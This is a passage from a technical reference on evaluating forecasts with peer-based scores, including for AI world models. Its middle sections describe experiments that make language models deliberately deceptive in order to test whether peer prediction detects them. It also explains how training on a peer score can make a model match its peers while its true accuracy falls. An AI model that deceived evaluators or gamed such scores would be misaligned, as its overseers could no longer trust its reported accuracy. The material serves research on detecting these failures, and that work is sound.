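An organiser can use resolved questions to measure how often a consensus is wrong and to test whether the substitute score works. To test the score, the organiser collects forecasts on questions whose outcomes are known or soon will be, and computes the substitute score without using the outcomes. The organiser then computes the ordinary Brier or log score and compares the two.

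The organiser should settle every detail of the substitute score before looking at the outcomes, including how to choose peers and estimate error rates. If the organiser tries ten versions and keeps the one that fits best, its good fit will be partly luck. The organiser should also tell forecasters the same thing about payment as on the questions that never resolve, since people who expect to be scored on outcomes may answer differently from those who expect to be scored against peers.

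### Four ways to compare the scores

The most common comparison is the rank correlation, which measures how similarly the two scores order the forecasters. It can be high even if the score being tested can't identify the best forecasters. Suppose 50 of 100 forecasters are careful and 50 are careless. A score that separates the two groups but orders forecasters at random within each has a rank correlation of about 0.75 with the true order. But on average, only two of its top ten would be in the true top ten.

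An organiser who wants to pick experts should therefore check directly how many of the people selected are actually among the best. This check ignores mistakes further down the ranking, but those mistakes matter if everyone is paid according to the score.

Neither comparison tests the level of the score. If every measured Brier loss is three quarters of the true one, the ranking is perfect, but a forecaster with a true loss of 0.28 has a measured loss of 0.21. She then appears to beat someone who always says 50%, whose loss is 0.25, although she does worse. The average level can also be right when the ranking is wrong. In the earlier example of 100 questions with 20 shared mistakes, the two forecasters' measured losses averaged 0.10, the same as their true losses, but the order was reversed.

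The last test compares the calibration curve estimated without outcomes to the one calculated from actual outcomes. It can reveal errors that cancel in the average loss, such as making 90% forecasts look overconfident and 60% forecasts look underconfident. It provides little evidence of whether the score rewards people for distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

The real curve can also mislead. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 questions, each asking whether a particular cardinal will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to five favourites, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to everyone else. One of her five favourites became pope, a rate of 20% rather than 10%, so she looks badly calibrated. But her average Brier loss is lower, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the first forecaster.

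### How many questions a test needs

Resampling shows how much a result depends on which questions happened to be in the test. The organiser draws 500 questions at random from a set of 500, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The organiser recomputes both scores and the comparison between them, then repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives a range of plausible values. If the score uses estimated error rates, the organiser has to re-estimate them each time, or the range will be too narrow.

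Bosse and colleagues resampled the Brier losses of AI forecasters 10,000 times. On 500 questions, Gemini 3 Pro had a loss of 0.141 with ordinary research and 0.132 with added research on smaller subquestions. The ranges for the two losses overlapped heavily (0.122 to 0.161 and 0.115 to 0.149). But the version with subquestions had the lower loss in 94.4% of the resamples, because each resample compared both versions on the same questions and much of the luck cancelled out.

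These figures imply that the difference between the two versions' losses on a single question had a standard deviation of about 0.13. An organiser can use this to estimate how many questions it takes to tell two forecasters apart:

questions needed = (2.8 × 0.13 / true gap in Brier loss)²

The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of finding a difference that is significant at the usual 5% level. The last column of the table assumes that half the outcomes are yes and that the organiser corrects the score for labels that are wrong 20% of the time.

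| True gap in Brier loss | Questions needed with real outcomes | Questions needed with corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 65 | 180 |
| 0.02 | 330 | 920 |
| 0.01 | 1,300 | 3,700 |

The first row is the gap between the best and worst of the five AI forecasters that Bosse and colleagues ranked on their full set of questions. A test with 50 questions can reliably detect only gaps larger than 0.05, so even the "true" ranking in a small test is partly luck. If luck and skill contribute equally to the variation in people's real losses, a perfect measure of skill would correlate at only 0.71 with those losses.

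The number of forecasters also limits how precisely the test can measure a correlation. With 12 forecasters, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.87, however many questions they answered.

Related questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Bosse and colleagues' full set includes 121 questions about diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and a single ceasefire could decide many of them. The organiser should draw such questions as a group when resampling, because drawing them separately would make the result look more certain than it is.

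### The test on 14 datasets

The most thorough test of this kind compared surrogate scores with real ones. Liu and colleagues used 14 sets of yes-or-no questions from three projects:

| Source | Datasets | Questions in each | Forecasters in each | How often the majority was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project | 4 | 94 to 122 | 948 to 3,086 | 90% to 96% |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 3 | 44 to 203 | 79 to 316 | 86% to 93% |
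| MIT studies by Prelec and colleagues | 7 | 50 to 90 | 20 to 51 | 58% to 76% |

The first two projects were forecasting tournaments. The MIT studies asked about existing facts, and in four of those datasets people answered only yes or no. Liu and colleagues used each person's final forecast on each question and left out anyone who had answered fewer than 15 questions.

The researchers compared surrogate scores with four other methods: a proper score, such as squared distance, measured against an adjusted crowd average; the peer truth serum; correlated agreement; and the determinant score. The last three were designed for yes-or-no answers, so the researchers treated a forecast of 70% as a "yes" with probability 0.7. They concede that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the other methods were designed for different purposes.

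Surrogate scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the real scores on nine of the 14 datasets. This held for the Brier score, the log score and a score based on how well a forecaster ranks the questions from least to most likely. All five methods had correlations above 0.5 on half of the datasets, and rank correlations were similar. The correlations fell slightly when Liu and colleagues used people's first or average forecasts in the tournaments instead of their final ones.

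The method did less well at finding the very best forecasters. Of the people in the top 10% by surrogate score, 40% were also in the top 10% by Brier score. That is four times what random selection would achieve and better than the rival methods, but most of the people selected were still not in the top 10% by Brier score. On the measure based on ranking questions, all five methods selected about equally well.

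Surrogate scores also understated real losses by about 20%. When Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results, the scores rose by only 0.73 to 0.84 points for each point of real loss. Shared mistakes would push the scores in this direction. Liu and colleagues suggest multiplying the scores by a constant such as 1.25, which wouldn't affect incentives or rankings. But they also report that the slope was closer to 1 among forecasters with low losses, so multiplying everyone's score by 1.25 could make the best forecasters look worse than they are.

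When the researchers kept only four or five forecasts per question, surrogate scores still had correlations above 0.5 on more than half of the datasets, and no other method did. However, scoring against the adjusted crowd average now produced more correlations above 0.8 and 0.9 for the Brier and log scores. This method doesn't require estimating error rates, so scarce data affect it less.

These correlations may partly reflect which questions people chose rather than their skill. People in the tournaments could answer different sets of questions, and someone who mostly answers easy ones will tend to have low real and surrogate losses. The tournaments also awarded prizes using real outcomes, so the test supports the statistical validity of surrogate scores but doesn't show how people would forecast if those scores determined their pay. The first study of reciprocal scoring did vary what people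 were paid for, but its reference panel was paid for accuracy.

Liu and colleagues suggest using their method for forecasts of whether studies will replicate. Organisers may have to pay forecasters before the replications are finished, but they can still test the score against the results once they arrive.

### Using peer scores to choose forecasters

If a score identifies good forecasters, their average forecast should be better than everyone's average. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, tested this with the same five kinds of score on 14 datasets from the same projects. They ranked people by score, then for each question averaged the forecasts of the best-ranked people who had answered it, using ten people or a tenth of the dataset's forecasters, whichever was more.

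Across the 14 datasets, the simple average of everyone's forecasts had a mean Brier loss of 0.145. The averages of the selected forecasters had losses of 0.111 to 0.115, which is 21% to 24% lower. (Wang and colleagues use Brier's doubled scale, so the figures here are half of theirs.) The table gives some of the results for selection by surrogate score:

| Dataset | Everyone's average | Selected forecasters' average |
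|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, first dataset | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Good Judgment Project, fourth dataset | 0.076 | 0.032 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, second dataset | 0.092 | 0.094 |
| MIT, second group judging state capitals | 0.174 | 0.058 |
| MIT, first group pricing artworks | 0.237 | 0.261 |
| Mean of all 14 | 0.145 | 0.113 |

The selected forecasters' average was significantly better on eight datasets and significantly worse on one, the artworks dataset. That failure is serious, because always answering 50% would have given a loss of 0.25. Selecting forecasters by any of the five scores made the average worse there. In a small group with a common bias, the people who agree most with the others may be those who share the bias most fully, but Wang and colleagues don't test that explanation.

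The choice between the five scores made no significant difference. About half of the people in any one score's top 30% were in the top 30% under all five, and only about 60% of those were among the most accurate 30%. Peer scores all use the same reports, so agreement between several of them isn't independent confirmation that a forecaster is accurate.

Wang and colleagues also compared their method with more elaborate ways of combining forecasts. A statistical model that jointly estimates the answers and each person's reliability was almost perfect on two groups judging state capitals, but did worse than always forecasting 50% on several other datasets. Selecting people by peer score was more consistent. Selection helped least in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, perhaps because each person answered fewer questions, which makes their scores noisier.

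### Short-run accuracy and long-run forecasts

Many organisers want to use short-run results to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which used reciprocal scoring in 2022, offers some evidence on whether this works. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved.

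Superforecasters and subject experts often made errors in the same direction. Both groups expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was, and both underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems achieved it in July 2025. The Brier losses against the outcome were 0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for experts. Scoring each group by its squared distance from the other's forecast would have given both a loss of only 0.004.

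Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and another that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to rare events that didn't happen and to quantities that change slowly. Algorithms like these are useful to include in a test. If a peer score ranks them below the human forecasters and the real score ranks them above, the peer score is rewarding something other than accuracy.

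Forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about existential risk. So few questions had resolved that the test could have missed a modest correlation. Even a strong correlation would have shown only what the better short-run forecasters believed about long-term risks, not whether they were right. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, which will allow a test over a longer period.

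### Larger test sets and leaked answers

A precise test needs a thousand or more questions, which human writers can rarely produce. To get 1,499 questions, Bosse and colleagues had AI agents draft 14,073 from 2,500 news articles and company reports. Most of the drafts failed a series of checks. An expert took 13 minutes per question to look up outcomes by hand, so looking up all 1,499 would take about 325 hours.

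Automatic resolution also introduces errors. The expert checked 100 questions and found two wrong answers and two questions that the agents should have cancelled. Even a few errors can distort the scores of confident forecasts. If 5% of outcomes were recorded the wrong way round, events that happen 95% of the time would seem to happen 90.5% of the time. The measured Brier loss of a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 95% would then rise from 0.048 to 0.088.

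The resolver can also make the same mistakes as the forecasters. Bosse and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to resolve most questions, and it was also the best forecaster. Any advantage this gave it was probably small, because only two of the resolver's answers in 100 were wrong, but using different models for the two jobs would be better.

A more serious problem arises when AI forecasters answer questions about past events, because they may already have access to the answers. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways this can happen:

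- The question itself may give the answer away. If a model in 2025 knows that someone can already check whether Queen Elizabeth lived to 100, it can infer that she didn't, since she would only have turned 100 in 2026. In one published dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for this kind of reason.
- Search engines don't reliably exclude later information. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic.
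- A model may know about events after its stated training cutoff. GPT-4o normally claimed to know nothing after October 2023, but described a meeting in November 2023 when told that its cutoff was a month later. Paleka and colleagues note that it could have guessed the date from earlier plans.
- Models may find and copy forecasts that people made on prediction markets.

Leaks like these can make a peer score look valid when it isn't. Suppose half the models in a test have memorised the outcomes of some questions. On those questions they agree and are right, so they do well on both the peer score and the Brier score, and the two scores correlate well. On questions that never resolve, there is no outcome to memorise, and that correlation disappears. Copied forecasts cause a similar problem, because a well-informed crowd may have forecast next month's election but not the effects of a policy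 that no government adopted.

The safest remedy is to use questions about events after a model's release. Bosse and colleagues mostly did this, but Gemini 3 Pro came out near the end of 2025, when many of the outcomes were already known. It made its forecasts from research that GPT-5 had gathered in October, with the October date in its instructions. This kept out later search results, but the model may still have seen later information in training. For organisers who must use past events, Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

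They also warn about forecasters who gamble on a single event that affects many questions. If an election is evenly matched, a model that treats one side's victory as certain will look excellent half the time. Testing over several separate periods, each with its own major events, makes this gamble less likely to succeed.

### From resolved questions to unresolvable ones

Passing the test shows that a score followed accuracy for the forecasters, questions and reference used in that test. To rely on the score for questions that never resolve, the organiser has to assume that the peers' error rates and the correlations between their errors are similar on those questions. Liu and colleagues consider it natural to assume that questions are alike when they concern studies published in one journal over a certain period. The assumption is harder to defend when the test questions are about next year's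 elections and the questions that never resolve are about the next century.

The organiser can compare several things across the two sets of questions without knowing any outcomes:

- how often peers agree, and how widely their forecasts are spread
- how many forecasts are close to 0% or 100%
- what error rates the surrogate method estimates for each set
- how many people answer each question, and whether they cite the same sources.

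If peers agree more on the unresolvable questions and cite fewer sources, they may be relying on a common starting point because they lack other evidence. In that case, the test result probably doesn't carry over to those questions.

It also helps to group the resolved questions by how long they took to resolve. If the correlation with real scores is 0.8 for questions that resolved within a month, 0.6 for those that took a year and 0.4 for those that took three years, the organiser has good reason to expect an even lower correlation for questions about the distant future.

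Rare events need a separate test because they hardly affect an average Brier loss. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set in which half of the events have a 50% chance and half have a 5% chance. A forecaster who perfectly predicts which rare events happen but has no special knowledge of the 50% events has a loss of 0.125. One who has no special knowledge of the rare events but predicts the 50% events somewhat better has a loss of about 0.10 and ranks first, so an organiser interested in catastrophes could easily choose the wrong forecaster.

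The peers' errors may differ between the resolved and unresolvable questions even if the two sets look the same in every observable way. In the last section's example, peers who agreed on 82% of questions could each have been wrong 10% of the time with unrelated errors, or 24% of the time with a correlation of 0.5. If the first description fits the resolved questions and the second fits the unresolvable ones, the peers will agree equally often on both, and the organiser will correct the scores for less than half of the errors the peers make on the unresolvable questions.

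## Applying the methods to an AI world model

An AI world model, such as the proposed Scientist AI, gives probabilities for statements about the world, including ones that nobody can check, such as a claim about what started a particular fire. The closest experiments so far test whether peer scores still work when the forecasters and their peers are all machines. They have used language models that answer in words, on questions whose answers the researchers knew.

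### Scoring an answer by how well it predicts other answers

Qiu and colleagues give each model one of three roles. The source and the target both answer the same question. The expert, a separate language model, calculates how probable the target's text is, once without the source's answer and once after reading it. The source's score is

log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

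In the fabrication example, a source that says "yes" raises the probability that the target says "yes" from 0.26 to 0.385. The source scores 0.39 if the target says "yes" and −0.18 if the target says "no". A source that saw "yes" expects to score 0.037 if it answers honestly and −0.036 if it lies. The average score of honest sources equals the mutual information between the two answers, which Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) proposed as a payment in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*. Models earn points only as sources, but they don't know which role they have, so they have reason to answer well as targets too.

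The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that all participants and experts share a prior. Qiu and colleagues prove a second theorem without this assumption. If everyone's prior comes from the same population, and the differences between priors are bounded, honesty is an approximate equilibrium once there are enough participants and experts. Suppose each question has four possible answers, one answer changes the probability of another by at most a factor of 2.7, and priors differ by at most the same factor. Their formula then requires nearly 1,500 participants and as many experts to guarantee with 95% probability that no model gains more than 0.1 by lying. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the experiments used only a handful, so the theorem doesn't explain the experimental results.

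In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama 3.1 8B less accurate by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They also had four copies of Llama 3.1 8B answer questions on 85 subjects, with one copy instructed to deceive, and used a model with only 135 million parameters as the expert. They used the scores to build 120,000 pairs of answers, one high-scoring and one low-scoring, and trained the weakened model to prefer the high-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Using the same small model, or one with 7 billion parameters, to judge the answers directly worked less well. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

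The same training had little effect on ordinary Llama models. So the experiment shows that peer scores can repair a known kind of damage, but not that they make an ordinary model more truthful.

### Do weaker experts work better?

Qiu and colleagues report that peer prediction resists deception better when the expert is much weaker than the participants. They had copies of the same model answer honestly or deceptively, and measured how well the scores distinguished the honest copies from the deceptive ones. Direct judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The trend also held for a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback.

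Their explanation is that an expert who already knows the answer hardly needs the source. A weak expert has to rely on the source to predict the target, so a misleading source harms its prediction more and scores worse. But the trend isn't smooth. When an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B competed, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, 44% with a 3-billion-parameter one and 74% with a 7-billion-parameter one.

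Telling right answers from honest mistakes is harder. The table shows the correlation between each answer's score and whether it was correct.

| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

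Qiu and colleagues say that correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no fact are always low. This explains little of the problem, because a score that separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly would still have a correlation of about 0.80 if half of the answers were right and the scores followed a bell curve. It also can't explain why the correlation turns negative with larger experts.

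Averaging over many questions makes the relationship between scores and accuracy clearer. Across subjects and models, the correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.50. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this is because models' priors differ less in science and mathematics. Many questions that never resolve, such as why a policy failed, seem more like humanities questions than mathematics questions.

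Whether honest answers score higher also depends on how many participants are deceptive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers earned more than honest ones once two participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on tasks with known answers and keeping the best, so even this method needs some known outcomes.

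The method's main limitation for a world model is that it scores text. The answers were typically 300 to 1,000 words long and included the model's reasoning, so the score depends mostly on that reasoning. A forecast of 70% would score well if it helped an expert predict what other models write, whether or not it was calibrated.

### Other scores for written answers

The expert's calculation needs the probabilities that a model assigns to words, which not every company makes available. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) avoids the need for them by asking a model whether two answers are about the same source, such as the same document. The score is the share of same-source pairs that the model recognises plus the share of different-source pairs that it rejects, minus 1. If it recognises 80% and rejects 70%, the score is 0.5.

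Robertson and Koyejo then rewrote answers to fool the evaluator. They measured the chance that a pair of faithful answers outscored a pair that included a problematic one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The chance was 0.70 to 0.77 with their method and 0.54 to 0.67 with models that judged quality directly. They warn that their method can fail if participants add useless shared material, as readers do when they all follow a study's title.

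A score that agrees with human ratings can still be easy to manipulate. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests scores on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. A good score should correlate with human ratings, fall when someone deletes content, and not rise when someone adds empty sentences or changes the tone. Language-model judges had the highest correlation with human ratings but were vulnerable to manipulation. Scores based on mutual information were much harder to manipulate. The paper's theory also assumes conditional independence, meaning that two answers are related only through the task.

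### Letting models train one another

Several groups have used peers' answers to improve models as well as to grade them. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), one model generates answers and three others judge whether they are correct. Each judge earns the determinant score against the other two. Over ten rounds, the judges adjust their probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" toward whatever scored higher, while the models' weights stay fixed. The generator earns a reward for matching the judges' majority.

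On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the judges' majority was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the best of four other methods. On ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions, it was right 87.0% of the time, compared with 78.0%. Much of the gain came from weak judges improving to about the level of a strong one. On ARC-Challenge, the strongest judge improved from 82.9% to 85.0%, while the other two rose from below 60% to about 86%. On GPQA, a much harder science test, accuracy rose from 18.1% to 22.5%, still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

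Chen and colleagues assume conditional independence because the judges run separately, but models that run separately can still have learned the same mistake. The generator and one judge are both Qwen2.5-7B, and another judge is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further. Chen and colleagues' proof that the judges become honest also requires the judges to start close to honesty and stay there.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, had three small models answer mathematics problems in turn, each after reading the earlier answers. The last answer is the reference. Each earlier model gets a score r, calculated like Qiu and colleagues' score except that the model acts as its own expert. It then trains on its own answer with weight

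1 / (1 + e^(r/3))

A score of 3 gives a weight of 0.27, and a score of −3 gives a weight of 0.73. The formula trains each model to repeat its own answer, so a larger weight makes a badly aligned answer more likely. Feng and colleagues say instead that the larger weight moves a model toward the group's answer. The improvement may have another cause, such as each model training on answers it wrote after reading the other models' answers.

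Accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, went from 21.4% to 25.5% on simultaneous equations, while training on majority answers gave 20.2%. In two of the nine combinations of model and problem set, the gain was smaller than the standard deviation across repeated runs. The models trained on the test problems themselves, without the answers, and Feng and colleagues leave tests on unseen problems to future work.

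Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, reward a model whenever its answer matches the majority of another model's answers. They trained models in pairs on mathematics problems, and each model gave 12 answers to each problem. Across seven tests of mathematics, programming and science, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 50.4% to 58.3% when paired with a Llama model. It reached 57.9% when trained on the correct answers. The smallest gain among the four models was 3.0 points.

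A model that trains on its own majority answers has no such outside check. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy collapsed late in this kind of training, and the model finished about 22 points behind the paired version on one mathematics test. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute such collapses to a "self-consistent illusion". Pairs of models that disagreed more also improved more. By the end of training, two models from the same family agreed on 80% of problems, and two from different families agreed on 68%. When one of the two also saw reworded problems, agreement fell to 60% and average accuracy was highest.

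Yang and colleagues also worked out when paired training leads to correct answers. In their simplified model, each question has one right and one wrong answer. Both models end up always right if their initial chances of being right add up to more than 1, and always wrong if they add up to less than 1. Models that start at 0.9 and 0.2 therefore both learn the right answer, while models that start at 0.6 and 0.3 both learn the wrong one, even though the better model would have learned the right answer by training alone. So paired training is most likely to entrench mistakes on hard questions, and an improvement in average accuracy can hide this.

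### Evaluating a model's probabilities

None of these methods checks stated probabilities, so the organiser has to combine several of the methods in this reference. Suppose a regulator has 10,000 reports of building fires, half of which began with an electrical fault, and a world model has estimated the probability of an electrical fault for each one. For simplicity, suppose its estimate is 80% for half of the fires and 20% for the rest. The regulator wants to know whether these estimates are better than a constant forecast of 50%, which has a Brier loss of 0.25 whatever caused the fires.

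The regulator first decides how it will use the score. Because it is evaluating a fixed model, the score needs to be statistically valid but not incentive compatible. The regulator should choose one version of the model in advance and leave the scoring rule out of the prompt.

Next the regulator chooses peers whose data and lineage are as separate as possible. For an AI peer, this means asking which model it descends from, what text it was trained on, whether that text included the world model's answers, and which documents it consults. The regulator picks the fire investigators' conclusions and a small statistical model that uses only electricity-meter readings. The investigators are the riskier choice, because the world model may have learned their habits from old fire reports.

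Before comparing opinions, the regulator scores predictions about things it can observe. A laboratory has examined the wiring from 1,000 of the fires. Suppose such an examination finds melted copper in 70% of electrical fires and 20% of others. The world model's beliefs imply melted copper in 60% of the fires to which it gives 80%, and in 30% of the rest. The laboratory actually finds it in 57.5% and 32.5%, respectively. The 57.5% implies that (0.575 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 75% of the fires in the 80% group were electrical, which gives a Brier loss of 0.19. Chance could change this loss by about 0.04, and the calculation depends on the 70% and 20% being right.

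The regulator can now compute a corrected score from the peers. The peers agree with each other on 82% of fires, and each agrees on 74% of fires with the outcome to which the world model gives more than 50%. These are the same figures as in the earlier calibration example. If the errors are unrelated, each peer is wrong on 10% of fires and the model's more likely outcome is correct on 80%. The model then looks perfectly calibrated, with a loss of 0.16.

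Errors that the peers share with each other make the model look worse than it is, and errors that they share with the model make it look better. Write e for a peer's error rate, w for the share of fires on which the world model favours the wrong side, and r for the correlation between their errors. Then

share of fires on which they disagree = w + e − 2we − 2r × √(w(1 − w) × e(1 − e))

The regulator solves this for w, and the Brier loss is 0.04 + 0.6w:

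| Correlation between the two peers' errors | Loss if r = 0 | Loss if r = 0.2 | Loss if r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.160 | 0.200 | 0.245 |
| 0.2 | 0.146 | 0.193 | 0.249 |
| 0.4 | 0.112 | 0.173 | 0.253 |

Finally, the regulator uses outcomes that it has kept hidden until now. Cameras recorded how 200 of the fires started. The regulator can score forecasts for these fires with an ordinary Brier loss, as *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) does for language models' forecasts of real events. The world model gave the wrong side the higher probability on 50 of the 200 fires, which again gives a loss of 0.19. Each peer was wrong on 26, including 12 on which the world model was also wrong. The correlation between the world model's errors and each peer's is therefore 0.19, with a 95% range of about 0.03 to 0.35.

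For correlations in that range, and for any row of the table, the loss lies between 0.12 and 0.23. Chance variation in the 10,000 answers widens this by about 0.01 at each end, so the regulator can report an estimated loss of 0.19 and a range of 0.11 to 0.24. Any loss in that range is better than always saying 50%, but the range is too wide to rank the model against a rival with a loss of 0.17. The result also depends on errors being related in the same way on fires that no camera recorded. Cameras are more common in shops than in homes, and if r is about 0.4 for fires in homes, the model may be no better there than always saying 50%.

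The regulator can also test the score by deliberately making the forecasts worse, as Xu and colleagues do with texts. Shuffling the world model's forecasts between fires should raise the loss from 0.19 to about 0.34. Changing every 80% to 95% and every 20% to 5% should raise it only to about 0.23. A score based only on mutual information would not detect the second change.

### When no peer knows as much as the model

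Copies of the world model are easy to produce and could serve as peers, but they share the mistakes they learned in training. Some of the disagreement between them is only noise, because language models generate text partly at random. Yang and colleagues found that exactly one of two identical models was right on 19% to 25% of problems before training, compared with 29% to 31% for two models from different families. An organiser who treats copies as independent would mistake random variation for separate evidence.

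If the world model is better informed than everyone else, it scores worse under reciprocal scoring or in a self-resolving market than a model that repeats what the others believe.

Surrogate scoring requires less of the peers. They only have to be informative and make errors unrelated to the model's, so weak peers mainly increase the number of questions the organiser needs. Training experiments also suggest that weaker peers can be useful. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy rose from 50.4% to 57.4% when Yang and colleagues paired it with a model less than half its size. But these models trained on mathematics problems, where a small model's majority answer is often right.

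People may know nothing useful about the questions where a world model would be most valuable, and no correction can make up for that. If a panel believes an outdated theory, correct forecasts may even lower the model's score, and no one can tell from the reports alone which side is mistaken.

Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed source can still score well, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. This works only if the answer includes information about those likely mistakes and the expert can use it. A forecast of 90% alone doesn't show why other people would say 60%.

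An organiser can sometimes create a better-informed peer by withholding evidence from the model. In the fire example, the world model could forecast from the first half of each case file, and an investigator who has read the whole file, including the laboratory report, could provide the reference. The investigator needs more evidence than the model had, but doesn't have to be more capable. The organiser can also give the model the whole file and have it forecast again. If its 80% forecasts fall to 70% on average, they were too high when judged against its later forecasts. But if the model misreads a certain kind of evidence, it will probably do so both times.

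### When developers train on the score

The first row of the fire table shows how training can make a valid score inaccurate. At first, the world model's errors are uncorrelated with the peers' errors, and its loss is 0.16. Then the developer trains the model to match the peers, and the correlation between their errors rises to 0.4. If the model still disagrees with the peers on 26% of fires, its measured loss stays at 0.16 while its true loss rises to 0.245.

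Simple rewards for agreement would also push the model's probabilities toward 0 or 1. A corrected Brier loss avoids this only while the error rates used in the correction stay accurate.

Feng and colleagues offer a more optimistic theory, in which models keep improving as long as the reference is better than they are. But their equations assume that the reference never gets worse. The equations also imply that any group with some initial ability eventually reaches 100% accuracy, but in the experiments, gains levelled off within five rounds of training and the models finished at between 15% and 90% accuracy.

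A developer who trains on a peer score should therefore keep some peers and some resolved questions out of training. After each round, the organiser can compare the measured loss with the true loss on fresh questions. If the measured loss falls and the true loss doesn't, the model is learning to match its peers rather than to forecast.

### Measurement or screening

The main argument for treating these scores as measurements is that they have worked in some demanding tests. Surrogate scores followed real scores closely on most of Liu and colleagues' 14 datasets, and a tiny expert helped Qiu and colleagues restore a damaged model's accuracy. For many questions the alternative is a human or AI judge, which a capable model may learn to mislead. Peer scores also take a manageable amount of computing. Qiu and colleagues needed 20 to 80 GPU hours to evaluate two models on 37,000 questions, compared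 with 10 to 30 for a direct judge on one model.

The language-model experiments mostly used mathematics problems and exam questions, where wrong answers are easy to recognise once the truth is known. Their results varied with the expert, the subject and the share of deceptive participants, sometimes enough to reverse the ranking. These are reasons to use the scores only to decide which forecasts people should examine more closely.

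Screening requires much less accuracy than measurement. Suppose one answer in ten is unfaithful, and a faithful answer outscores an unfaithful one 77% of the time, the rate Robertson and Koyejo's method achieved on pairs under attack. If the scores of both kinds of answer follow bell curves of the same width, examining the lowest-scoring fifth would catch about half of the unfaithful answers. But about 6% of the answers that pass would still be unfaithful, so passing is weak evidence that an answer is sound.

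The fire example meets a higher standard because the regulator has physical evidence, recorded outcomes for similar fires and a conclusion that holds for a range of plausible correlations. With that support, a score can reasonably count as measuring the model's accuracy on such fires. Forecasts about the next century have no comparable outcomes, so peer scores are better suited to finding the ones that need a closer look.
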